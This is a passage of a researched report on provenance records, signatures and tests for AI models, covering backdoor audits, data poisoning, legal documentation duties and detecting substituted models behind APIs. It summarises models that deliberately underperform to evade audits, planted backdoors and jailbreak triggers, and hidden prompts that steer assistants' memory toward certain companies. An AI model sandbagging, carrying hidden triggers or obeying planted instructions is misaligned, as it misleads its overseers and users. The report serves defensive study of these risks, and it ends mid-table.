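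In AuditBench, tools that used access to the weights to read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only text. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. But they also cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

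### Has anyone done this to a released model?

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks of this kind are already happening. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly placed text in public code repositories in 2025 that later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety rules. Their only source is an article that Pliny co-wrote.

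The claim may be true, but a working phrase does not prove it. The jailbreaks in ToxScreen show that a phrase can defeat a model's safety training without being a planted trigger. Only DeepSeek could make it possible to confirm the claim, which would require finding the text in its training data and, ideally, comparing R1 with a model trained without that text.

ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a better-documented case, in which Microsoft found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in web links collected from email traffic over 60 days. The prompts were instructions for AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it changes the memory an assistant keeps about its user, not the model's weights, so the behaviour was not planted during training.

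There is stronger evidence that attackers could reach training data than that they have planted a working backdoor in a released model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, but they stress that their own experiments did not carry an attack through to a finished product. The shortage of confirmed cases is some reason to think that successful attacks are uncommon, since clumsy attackers would probably have been caught. But it is weak evidence about careful attackers, whose backdoors would pass the tests most buyers run.

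### Testing a model of unknown origin

Tests can still reveal a lot about a model that comes with no record of its training. If an auditor finds a phrase that reliably makes the model write insecure code, anyone can reproduce the result, and the buyer has good reason to reject the model whether somebody planted the behaviour or it arose by accident. Audits are also fairly good at finding behaviour that appears in many conversations.

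A clean result is harder to use, because the detection rate depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose an analyst thinks a planted backdoor is as likely to have a varied response as a fixed one. If a scanner catches 88% of fixed-response backdoors and no varied-response ones, it catches 44% overall. By Bayes' rule, a clean scan would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.56%. If records ruled out varied responses, the same scan would lower it from 1% to about 0.12%.

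Whether tests find a planted behaviour depends as much on how the model learned it as on the behaviour itself. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. An auditor who finds nothing in a model of unknown origin does not know which of these rates applies, or whether either does.

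## What should a provenance record contain?

The value of a clean scan depends on how the model learned, which a provenance record can show if it contains the right facts. Developers could log almost anything about a training run. To choose what to include, they can start with the claims they want a test to support and record any fact that would change how a reader interprets the result.

### Working back from the claims

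A developer who claims that a model has a general ability has to consider how test questions could have reached it. The record therefore needs the *source* and *collection date* of every dataset. Text collected in March cannot contain an exam first published in June, although it can contain the documents the exam was based on. The record also needs the rule behind each *filter* and the number of items it removed. Saying that staff "removed benchmark questions" means little without the rule, because common filters left nearly all the reworded copies in Olmo 3's training data. Under *test exposure*, the developer lists each test it reports, how staff searched the data for it, and what they found. If staff didn't search for a test, the developer writes "not searched" so that readers don't assume a search found nothing.

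*Labellers*, the people who write or judge training examples, matter most when they also mark the model's test. If a labelling firm has misunderstood a tax rule, the model will learn the mistake and the firm will mark the resulting wrong answers correct. The record should state who labelled what and under which instructions, and how often labellers disagreed.

A new model can also inherit problems from its *parent models*, meaning its base model and any model that wrote its *synthetic data*. For each parent, the record needs the exact version, not just a product name, and a link to the parent's own record if there is one.

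The record should identify the *graders* and include a sample of the inputs they actually received, because claims about readable reasoning depend on both. A record of only the intended design would have missed Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning to its reward code. The developer should also record how many *checkpoints* it compared and on which tests, because choosing the best of twenty raises the apparent score.

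*Training code and settings* include software versions and the random numbers used in training. In some simple models, those random numbers can hide a backdoor. The record should also list *known errors* and the date staff found each one. Staff often find errors after release, so the record itself needs version numbers.

### Datasheets and model cards

One of the two best-known forms of documentation, both from 2018, is the *datasheet for datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists what a datasheet covers as a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. That includes much of what an evaluator needs to know about one dataset. But a developer who combines 300 datasets would need 300 datasheets, and none of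 them would describe the mixture or what the developer removed from it.

*Model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed in the same year, are short documents that explain what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software vendor Red Hat want the cards to say more about which data trained and fine-tuned the model, where the data came from, and how staff cleaned it. Fuller cards would still have the weakness that Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIBoMGen*, which is that creators write the cards by hand and nobody can guarantee that they are accurate or complete without outside checks.

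### Formats that software can read

Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset so that software can find and load it. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, creator, licence, files and structure, and an extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data. Croissant covers only datasets, so it has no fields for the history of a model trained on them.

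SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), an inventory of a program's components. A company with an SBOM can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its products. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries have set out the minimum contents of an SBOM.

SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, can link a model to its training datasets and, separately, to its test datasets. Software could flag a dataset that appears in both lists, though it would miss a copy under another name. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can include a model card in the inventory and list a component's ancestors. Neither has a dedicated field for what a grader received or how the developer chose between checkpoints, so the developer would have to record both in free text. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, few organisations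 have adopted these inventories, partly because maintaining them by hand takes effort and the competing formats are sometimes incompatible.

### The AI bill of materials

An *AI bill of materials* extends the software inventory to models, datasets and services. *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), published in May 2026, is the most official list of its contents. The working group includes CISA, its counterparts in the other G7 countries and the European Commission. Their list describes about 50 elements in seven groups: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

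The guidance covers much of the history an evaluator needs. For datasets, this includes origin, collection method, curation, labelling, and how any synthetic data was created. For models, it includes a hash of the weights, the training techniques, and the lineage, with any models used for fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's output). Authors who cannot establish a model's version or hash should mark it as unknown.

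But there is no element for what the graders received, how the developer chose a checkpoint, or whether test questions were in the training data, probably because the document's purpose is security. The French agency ANSSI's notice about the guidance, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), emphasises faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches. A security team that learns of a poisoned dataset needs to know which products contain it, and can act without knowing any test scores.

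In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticise the guidance on other grounds. They argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for organisations to complete consistently, and that the drafters did not build on input from a wide range of stakeholders. Their own starter list separates fields that most organisations could fill in today, such as dataset names, versions, suppliers and licences, from fields that need more work. The second group includes the data's origin, lineage and processing history, because a company further down the chain may be unable to find these out or express them in a standard form.

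That order makes sense for getting companies started, but it postpones the fields that matter most for interpreting a test score. Someone who knows only a dataset's name and supplier cannot tell whether it contains the test questions.

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a prototype that removes some of the manual work. Developers submit their data, model and settings to a platform that runs the training itself, records the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. Because developers cannot run other code on the platform, the record does not depend on their honesty about the training step. In exchange, they have much less freedom, because the prototype supports only pre-approved TensorFlow jobs that classify things or predict numbers. It also covers only the training step, so if the uploaded data contain test questions, the platform will produce an accurate record of a contaminated dataset.

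### A worked record

Suppose a housing charity in California wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions. It downloads an open-weight base model (one whose weights are public), fine-tunes it on 12,000 examples, of which a commercial model wrote 8,000, and then briefly trains it with reinforcement learning. The charity tests the assistant on a public housing-law exam, where it answers 261 of 300 questions correctly, or 87%. The table shows the full record for this invented example.

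| Field | Entry | What the charity can vouch for | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Version 1.2, compressed; hash of the file | Everything | None, if the tested file has the same hash |
| Base model | 8 billion weights; hash of the downloaded file | Which file it used | None by itself |
| Base model's training data | "Public web text to June 2025", from its model card | Nothing; inherited unverified | General ability; no planted behaviour |
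| Base model's graders | Not stated | Nothing | Readable reasoning |
| Advice-line data | 4,000 questions from 2023–2025, names removed | Everything | None |
| Labellers | Six advisers; on 400 questions answered twice, they disagreed on 28 | Everything | Small differences in accuracy |
| Synthetic data | 8,000 examples from March 2026; prompts and product name kept | The text and prompts, but not which weights produced them | General ability; no planted behaviour |
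| Generator's training data | Not stated | Nothing | The same |
| Filters and removals | 310 duplicates; 22 examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the exam | Everything | General ability, since reworded copies may remain |
| Training code and settings | Code version, libraries, settings, random seed | Everything | None |
| Grader | An open-weight model; instructions kept; no reasoning in 100 inputs that staff read | What it received, within sampling error | Readable reasoning |
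| Checkpoints | Best of 12 on 200 private questions | Everything | The score on those 200 questions |
| Test exposure | Own data searched for exact copies; parents' data unknown | Its own data only | General ability |
| Known errors | 150 synthetic answers give an outdated limit on deposits | Everything found so far | Accuracy on deposits |

The charity can safely claim that this file answered 261 of the 300 questions correctly, but it doesn't know how well the assistant would do on similar questions it has never seen, because the exam may have been in either parent's training data.

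It would also help a lot if the parent models' makers could establish that no more than 30 of the exam questions, in any wording, were in their data. If the charity had also ruled out copies in its own data, the worst case would be that the assistant answered all 30 correctly from memory and would otherwise have failed them all. Without those 30 answers, its score would have been 231 out of 300, or 77%. A limit on exposure lets a reader work out a minimum score like this, apart from ordinary sampling error, which isn't possible when exposure is listed as "unknown".

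The charity can fix part of the problem without the makers' help by having advisers write 100 new questions about invented tenancies. If the assistant again gets 87% right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

The charity would probably also want to claim that its fine-tuning helped. Suppose the base model scored 72% on the same exam. If the base model had memorised some answers, both scores would be inflated, perhaps unequally. But if the commercial model had memorised the exam and reworded some of its questions in the synthetic examples, only the fine-tuned model's score would be inflated, and part of the 15-point gain would come from leaked questions. The charity owns the synthetic examples, so it can search them for questions similar in meaning to the exam's, or train again without them and compare the scores.

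The charity has no comparable remedy for a planted behaviour, because two of the assistant's parent models have unknown histories and a clean test result is not evidence against a rare trigger from either. The grader is a less serious problem. By the rule of three, finding no reasoning in 100 random inputs means that fewer than about 3% of inputs contained any. The charity could lower that limit by reading more inputs, but it cannot do this for the graders that trained the base model.

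Friedman and Leiserson would want the "not stated" entries to stay in the record. They argue that organisations should document "known unknowns", such as data of uncertain origin or models that unknown people have modified. Leaving those entries out would make the record look tidier but mislead its readers.

### How good are real records?

Mahari and colleagues checked the documentation of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 widely used collections. They focused on licences, which matter legally and are easier to check than most of a dataset's history. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, listed no licence for 69–72% of them. The auditors searched for the licence each dataset's author had given and reduced the share without one to about 30%, so much of the missing information existed but wasn't listed on the sites.

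They also report that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Their detailed counts show that these figures count a missing label as too permissive if the dataset's author had restricted its use. Outright contradictions were less common. On Hugging Face, 122 of the 1,858 datasets, or about 7%, were labelled as allowing commercial use although their authors had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Many errors seem to have arisen because contributors assumed that the licence for a project's code also covered its data.

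Sources were harder to trace than licences. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to find the original sources of the text, which repackaging had often obscured. Even then, 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators had not identified. The auditors left out datasets related to common benchmarks, so their audit cannot be used to judge how well developers document exposure to test data.

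*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and larger measurement. The researchers started from the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept about 152,000 that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of a model that did. They could link only 26% of these to an identifiable dataset, even counting datasets listed for an ancestor. Of the dataset names on the model cards, 19% matched no dataset they could find.

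They also measured how information disappears as one component becomes part of another. They looked at datasets and models with common open licences, which require users to pass on the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets included the full licence text. When a dataset had complete paperwork, 28% of the models trained on it preserved the notice, and only 6% of applications preserved the notice of a properly documented model. Ordinary software does better, as 74% of the applications had complete licence documents of their own. A missing copyright notice does not affect a test score, but developers who drop a short text that the licence obliges them to keep are unlikely to pass on voluntary notes about filters and graders.

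Large companies' records may have got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added indicators and companies that year, so the two averages cover different sets of firms and questions. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least, and the report also found problems with how they disclose overlap between training and test data.

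### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and a California statute require some developers to document their training data.

| Duty | Who has it | Who can read the result | What an evaluator would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices | Regulators | Access; what graders received |
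| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models | Their developers, except for most open-source models | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model get a shorter version | Access; overlap with particular tests |
| EU public summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Anyone | Smaller websites; overlap with particular tests; graders |
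| California's training-data disclosure law (AB 2013) | Those who make or substantially modify generative AI for public use in California | Anyone | Exact versions; the model that wrote synthetic data; overlap with particular tests |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the most detailed. Providers must examine their data for gaps and bias, and document where the data came from, how people selected, labelled and cleaned them, and how the provider tested the system. Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act does not require an AI bill of materials as such. However, in its briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that following the G7 guidance could help companies meet some of their obligations. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028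 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. For the public summary, developers fill in a European Commission template, listing the largest public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. The list is useful to copyright holders with large websites, but the charity's exam might be on a small site for law students, well outside the top 10%.

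California's law, in force since January 2026, would require the charity to post a summary of its training data, including the data's sources, approximate size, collection dates and cleaning, whether it contains personal information, and whether the charity used synthetic data. The charity could write this summary from the record above in an afternoon. The law does not require the charity to name the commercial model, search for exam questions or describe the grader.

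In Europe the charity would have even less to do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 12,000 examples would take a tiny fraction of that.

These laws mainly serve people whose work or personal data went into a model, and regulators who supervise risky uses. An evaluator needs narrower information about a particular test, which none of the public documents has to include.

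### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies have a commercial interest in hiding their data, because the choice and proportions of training text are among the few things that distinguish one developer's model from another's, and a rival could copy them from a complete record. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, which leaves these fields blank for the most widely used models. Mahari and colleagues add that naming sources invites closer scrutiny over copyright, but this reason for secrecy deserves less sympathy from a customer.

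Developers can protect most of the recipe by giving different readers different levels of detail. The public might get the model's identity, dates, general types of data, known errors and the results of searches for named tests. Evaluators and business customers could see the list of datasets, the parent models and the graders' instructions under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could inspect the most sensitive material, such as the raw text and samples of what the graders received, on the developer's premises and publish only conclusions.

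Such an arrangement would often be enough to support the claim. To calculate a minimum score, the charity needs only an upper limit on how many of the 300 exam questions were in the parent models' data. That number would be almost useless to a competitor. Friedman and Leiserson similarly suggest that customers ask for attestations or third-party assessments instead of full details. An attestation is reliable only if the supplier is honest and careful, though Friedman and Leiserson note that contract law and laws against false claims give suppliers some reason to be accurate. A later section discusses whether a developer could prove such an answer without revealing the data.

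Privacy limits what the charity can publish. Tenants who called its advice line did not agree to have their questions posted online, so the record describes the questions without reproducing them. If the charity published a hash of every question, anyone with a tenant's exact words could compute the hash and confirm that the tenant had sought advice. Publishing a single hash of the whole file avoids this. If a tenant later has a question deleted, that hash will no longer match the file, so the charity should log the deletion and publish a new hash.

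Too much detail can also help attackers. Someone who wanted to poison the next model could use a public list of every website a developer crawls, with dates, to work out which pages to edit and when. The developer should still record the full list, but this risk is a good reason to keep it in a restricted tier.

The amount of work a provenance record takes depends mostly on when people do it. A training program can save its settings, software versions and file hashes automatically, and Vandendriessche and colleagues found that generating their signed records slowed training negligibly. Reconstructing the history afterwards is far more laborious, as the volunteers who read 500 papers found. Friedman and Leiserson warn that until organisations agree on the minimum contents, some will invest too little and others will collect data that hardly help them manage risk.

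The hardest entries for small organisations like the charity are those about parent models, which they cannot fill in themselves. The base model's maker could fill them in once, and everyone who fine-tunes the model could then cite that record.

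## How can a record and a test result be tied to one model?

A record of a base model helps the housing charity only if the charity can confirm that the record describes the exact file on its computers. Similarly, readers of a test result need to know which model produced the score and whether it is the one they plan to use. A name and version number are not enough for either purpose. Cryptographers developed stronger methods decades ago, and AI developers are now borrowing them from web security and software distribution.

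### Hashing a file and a whole corpus

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit (32-byte) number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are 2^256 possible values, so two different files will almost certainly never share a hash by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. If the charity hashes its download and gets the number the maker published, it has the maker's file.

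A hash mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash but not the model's behavior. A hash can therefore show whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ.

A developer could hash an entire training corpus in the same way, but anyone who wanted to check one part would then need all of it. A *Merkle tree*, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, avoids this. The developer splits the corpus into pieces called shards and hashes each one. Software then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the *root*, remains. For four shards with hashes A, B, C and D, leaving out some technical padding,

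root = H(H(A, B), H(C, D)).

To show that the third shard belongs to the corpus, the developer supplies the shard, the hash D and the combined hash H(A, B). The checker hashes the shard to get C, combines C with D, combines the result with H(A, B), and compares the answer with the published root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a corpus of 1,048,576 (2^20) shards needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of all the shard hashes would take about 34 million bytes.

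An evaluator usually wants to know that a test question was *not* in the training data. If the developer builds a Merkle tree with each document as a leaf and sorts the leaves by hash, the developer can prove that no document is an exact copy of the question by showing the two neighbouring leaves between which its hash would fall. But adding a space or rewording the question changes the hash, so somebody still has to search the text. An auditor who does this on the developer's premises can recompute the tree's root to confirm that the data is the corpus named in the model's record.

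Developers also have to decide how detailed their record of the data should be. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, left this open. A company could record only a dataset's address, or it could encode every example in a structure that lets someone check whether training used a particular one. At the time, Google's data provenance covered where the data came from but could not yet show that nobody had altered them.

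### Signatures and public logs

Anyone can publish a hash, so readers also need to know who vouches for it. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and a document's hash to compute a *digital signature*. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document.

A public key is just a number, so it has to be linked to a person or organisation. Traditionally, a certificate authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate. The open-source project Sigstore has a simpler method: the signer logs in through an existing account, and the software creates a key for that occasion. The instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to enter the identity they expect. This step is easy to overlook, but it is essential because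 a stranger can upload a model under a slightly misspelt version of a famous laboratory's name and sign it with a signature that is valid for the stranger's own account.

Ease of use matters because developers skip security steps that take effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already let developers sign their uploads but that few did, probably because looking after a long-lived key takes a lot of work and is easy to get wrong.

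A signature also does not establish when somebody signed, since signers can set their own clocks. A public *append-only log* can help. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for the certificates that identify secure websites, but they note that the mechanism would work for any data. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp for each submitted entry. The entries form a Merkle tree whose root changes as the log grows. The operator can issue a short *consistency proof* that the new tree contains every old entry, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of about a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. An operator who had altered an old entry could not produce a valid proof, so anyone who had saved an earlier root would notice.

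A log lets the people concerned find false entries, though it does not prevent them. For example, a laboratory can watch for models signed in its name that it never released. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different readers. Readers would have to compare roots with one another to detect this, and the specification leaves the methods to others. Until readers can make that comparison, they have to treat the operator as a trusted third party.

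Logs could settle some of the questions about contamination raised in earlier sections. Suppose the charity logs the hash of its assistant on 1 May, and an examination board writes a new exam in June. The log entry would be evidence that the weights are older than the exam. A tester can also log the hash of a private set of questions before a test and publish the questions afterwards. Readers can then confirm that the tester did not drop any questions after seeing the answers.

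### Linking the steps

An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named step used certain inputs and produced certain outputs. The open framework in-toto provides a standard form for these statements. Each statement identifies its inputs and outputs by hash, so a reader can join them into a chain. The chain below is for the charity's assistant, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

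| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Advice-line questions 3f9a; synthetic examples 70c4 | Training set c27e |
| Fine-tune | Base model 51b7; training set c27e; code e806 | Weights 9a3d |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights 9a3d; grader 2bf1; code e806 | Weights 64ce |
| Compress | Weights 64ce | Released model 8d10 |
| Test | Released model 8d10; exam f5a2; harness 17eb | 261 of 300 correct |

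A reader can trace the score through the hashes 8d10, 64ce and 9a3d to the training set and the base model. The reader can't trace it past the base model, 51b7, unless that model's maker has published its own attestations. If somebody replaced the training set after filtering, the fine-tuning statement would list a hash other than c27e, and the reader would see the mismatch.

The chain exposes changes made between steps but not changes made within a step. If a dishonest employee adds examples while the filter is running, the filtering statement will still contain the correct hash of the altered output. How much a reader can rely on the statement therefore depends on who or what produced it. SLSA, a software-security standard that grew out of Google's internal controls, grades statements on this basis, and the levels below come from its *Build* specification.

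| Level | Requirement | What forging the record would take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built | Almost nothing; the record may be unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | A hardened platform isolates jobs from each other and keeps the signing key away from users' code | Exploiting a flaw beyond most attackers' abilities |

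Level 1 mainly guards against honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong checkpoint. Level 2 deters employees who might lose their jobs for attacking it, but only level 3 protects the build from tampering while it runs.

These levels suit ordinary software, which a script can usually rebuild easily. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain why they suit model training poorly. Runs are long and expensive, so engineers sometimes add data or code to a job already under way, and the specialised hardware is difficult to isolate. Staff may also improvise steps that no central configuration records. Google was signing records that tied each model to the account that trained it, and was exploring whether its existing file-access logs could reconstruct the rest. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that adding provenance to an established training process is hard, and recommended starting with a unique identifier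 for every version of every dataset and model.

Developers now have a common format for signing a model at release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature over a list of files and their hashes. The files can include the weights, the configuration, any datasets, and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Signing all of them matters because someone could change a model's answers by editing only its configuration. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the file list is an in-toto statement, stored with its signature in an envelope inside a Sigstore bundle.

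When the format launched in June 2025, it had no developed fields for training data or hardware, although its designers planned to add them. A model signed this way is therefore firmly linked to its publisher, but not necessarily to its training history.

### Two systems and a proposal

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a prototype that runs training on a controlled platform, and measured how much time automatic attestation adds. After each job, the platform hashes the data, the model and the logs, signs an in-toto statement, and produces a signed bill of materials. These steps took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. They made up about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% for the longest.

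Those jobs ran on a single modest machine, and larger files take longer to hash. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, one processor would need 16 seconds for a 16-gigabyte model and nearly three hours for a ten-terabyte corpus. Both times are short compared with a training run of several weeks, and a Merkle tree lets many processors share the work, so hashing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

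Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects changes to stored files, as a hash check should. Anyone can submit the bill of materials, the attestation or a single file for checking. In their wider threat evaluation, they reason through possible attacks but do not report trying them. They acknowledge that an attacker who escaped from the isolated environment could compromise the process. A single key signs everything in the prototype, so if it were stolen, every record would be in doubt.

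An earlier Microsoft design covered more components. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) adapted a system for authenticating news photographs and video. It proposed a signed manifest for every dataset, software package and model, and optionally for the test set. Each manifest contains hashes and can point to its sources, so a fine-tuned model's manifest would identify the base model. Training software would verify the manifests before starting, or check the data piece by piece while reading it.

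Training reads data in small batches, and engineers often try several batch sizes before choosing one. Checking the data piece by piece therefore requires the manifest to include a set of hashes for each size they might try. The design also uses a shared ledger, which records the order in which people published their manifests without relying on anyone's clock.

Stokes and colleagues built the system as a web service but reported no measurements for machine learning, and they referred readers to the paper on the earlier media system for the ledger's speed. Their title also claims too much, because the manifests can prevent an attacker from altering a dataset only after its creator signs it. If 250 poisoned web pages were already in the crawl, the creator would sign them with the rest of the data.

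*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using such records in a gate that checks each model, dataset or package before anyone in an organisation can train with it or deploy it. The gate looks for signed claims about the component's data, code, software environment and settings, and for release claims such as its file format and the results of security scans and basic tests. It then allows the component, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review. For example, if a team downloaded an unsigned checkpoint in a file format that allows hidden code to run when somebody opens it, the gate would quarantine the checkpoint and list what was missing.

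This four-page position paper describes planned experiments but reports no results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules, which would not show how often the gate stopped an attack. They acknowledge that the scheme depends on suppliers signing their components, and many do not, and that scanning a file cannot reliably reveal a subtle backdoor. They do not claim that the gate would stop attackers who adapt to it.

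### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular document. It is not evidence that the data were sound, because the Merkle root of a contaminated corpus will also verify.

A signature doesn't show that the signer was honest or careful. A developer can sign the statement "we found no exam questions in our data" without having searched. In an opinion article in Business Today, Pal, Rai and Nag argue that frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto move the problem, because readers now have to trust whoever made the attestation. They also point out that a backdoored checkpoint can have a complete and valid chain of attestations.

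Moving the trust can still be worthwhile. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a planted behaviour in a downloaded model at 1%, with 0.6 percentage points from a possible swap of the file after release and 0.4 from poisoned data or a dishonest insider. A valid signature from the expected maker nearly eliminates the first risk, so the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Further signature checks on the released file will not lower it, because the remaining risk arose before anyone signed.

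### When the tested model is not the one people use

Even an honest test may have been run on a different model from the one the public receives. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a score of 1417 that put it second on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta had obtained the score with what its announcement called an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. Users noticed that this version gave longer answers with many more emojis than the model they could download.

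LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. When they added the released version, it came in 32nd. Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, so the votes accurately measured a model that nobody could download. If the leaderboard and the download page had each displayed a hash of the weights, anyone could have seen that the hashes did not match.

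Hashes help less when customers use a model through a hosting service, because they never receive a file to check. They send text to an *endpoint*, an address where the service runs the model, and receive text back. The service can save money by running something other than the original weights. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a compressed copy runs on far fewer chips. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a more tempting substitution, in which a service advertises a model with 405 billion weights but serves its 70-billion-weight relative.

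A model's own developer can also change it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further fine-tuning, more reinforcement learning, compression, distillation and new standing instructions among the changes that may happen after deployment. Pal, Rai and Nag cite a test on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. If a report named the model only as "GPT-4", readers could not tell which result applied.

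In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found signs that some resellers substitute a different model for the one they claim to offer. They studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where the answers come from. Many customers are in countries where the official services are unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, and 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

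Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, with eight models on each. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Some answers sold as GPT-5 looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Other mismatches were milder, such as a newer version of Gemini in place of an older one. They stress that a match supports the suspicion of substitution but does not prove it or reveal the seller's intentions.

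One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to run Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. An ordinary benchmark might not have revealed the switch. In the researchers' own tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's own service, scored 45%. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

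### Detecting a substitute from outside

Testers can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects several continuations of the same prompts from each source and compares the texts position by position. If continuations from different sources match less often than continuations from the same source, the sources probably differ. Because a language model's output is partly random, the test estimates how much variation would arise by chance by repeatedly drawing two samples from the trusted copy and comparing them.

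In simulations with 25 prompts and ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Watermarking subtly alters word choices so that a provider can later recognise its own output.) The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could always distinguish unrelated models, but it distinguished Llama 3.1's 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions only 75% of the time. This is a significant weakness because a provider might be most tempted to substitute a smaller model from the same family.

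In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and they used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints, while chance alone should have produced fewer than one false alarm. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

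The results do not show why the endpoints differed. An error in the software that picks each word could have the same effect as deliberate compression. The size of the difference was also only moderately related to accuracy on coding tasks. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the companies did not know about the research before publication. The services have had two years to change, so the figures may no longer describe them.

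Zhang and colleagues used the same test alongside *fingerprinting*, in which software sends carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. To measure the error rates, they built three endpoints that served the claimed model and three that served a known substitute.

| Method | What the tester needs | Substitutes or alterations missed | False alarms |
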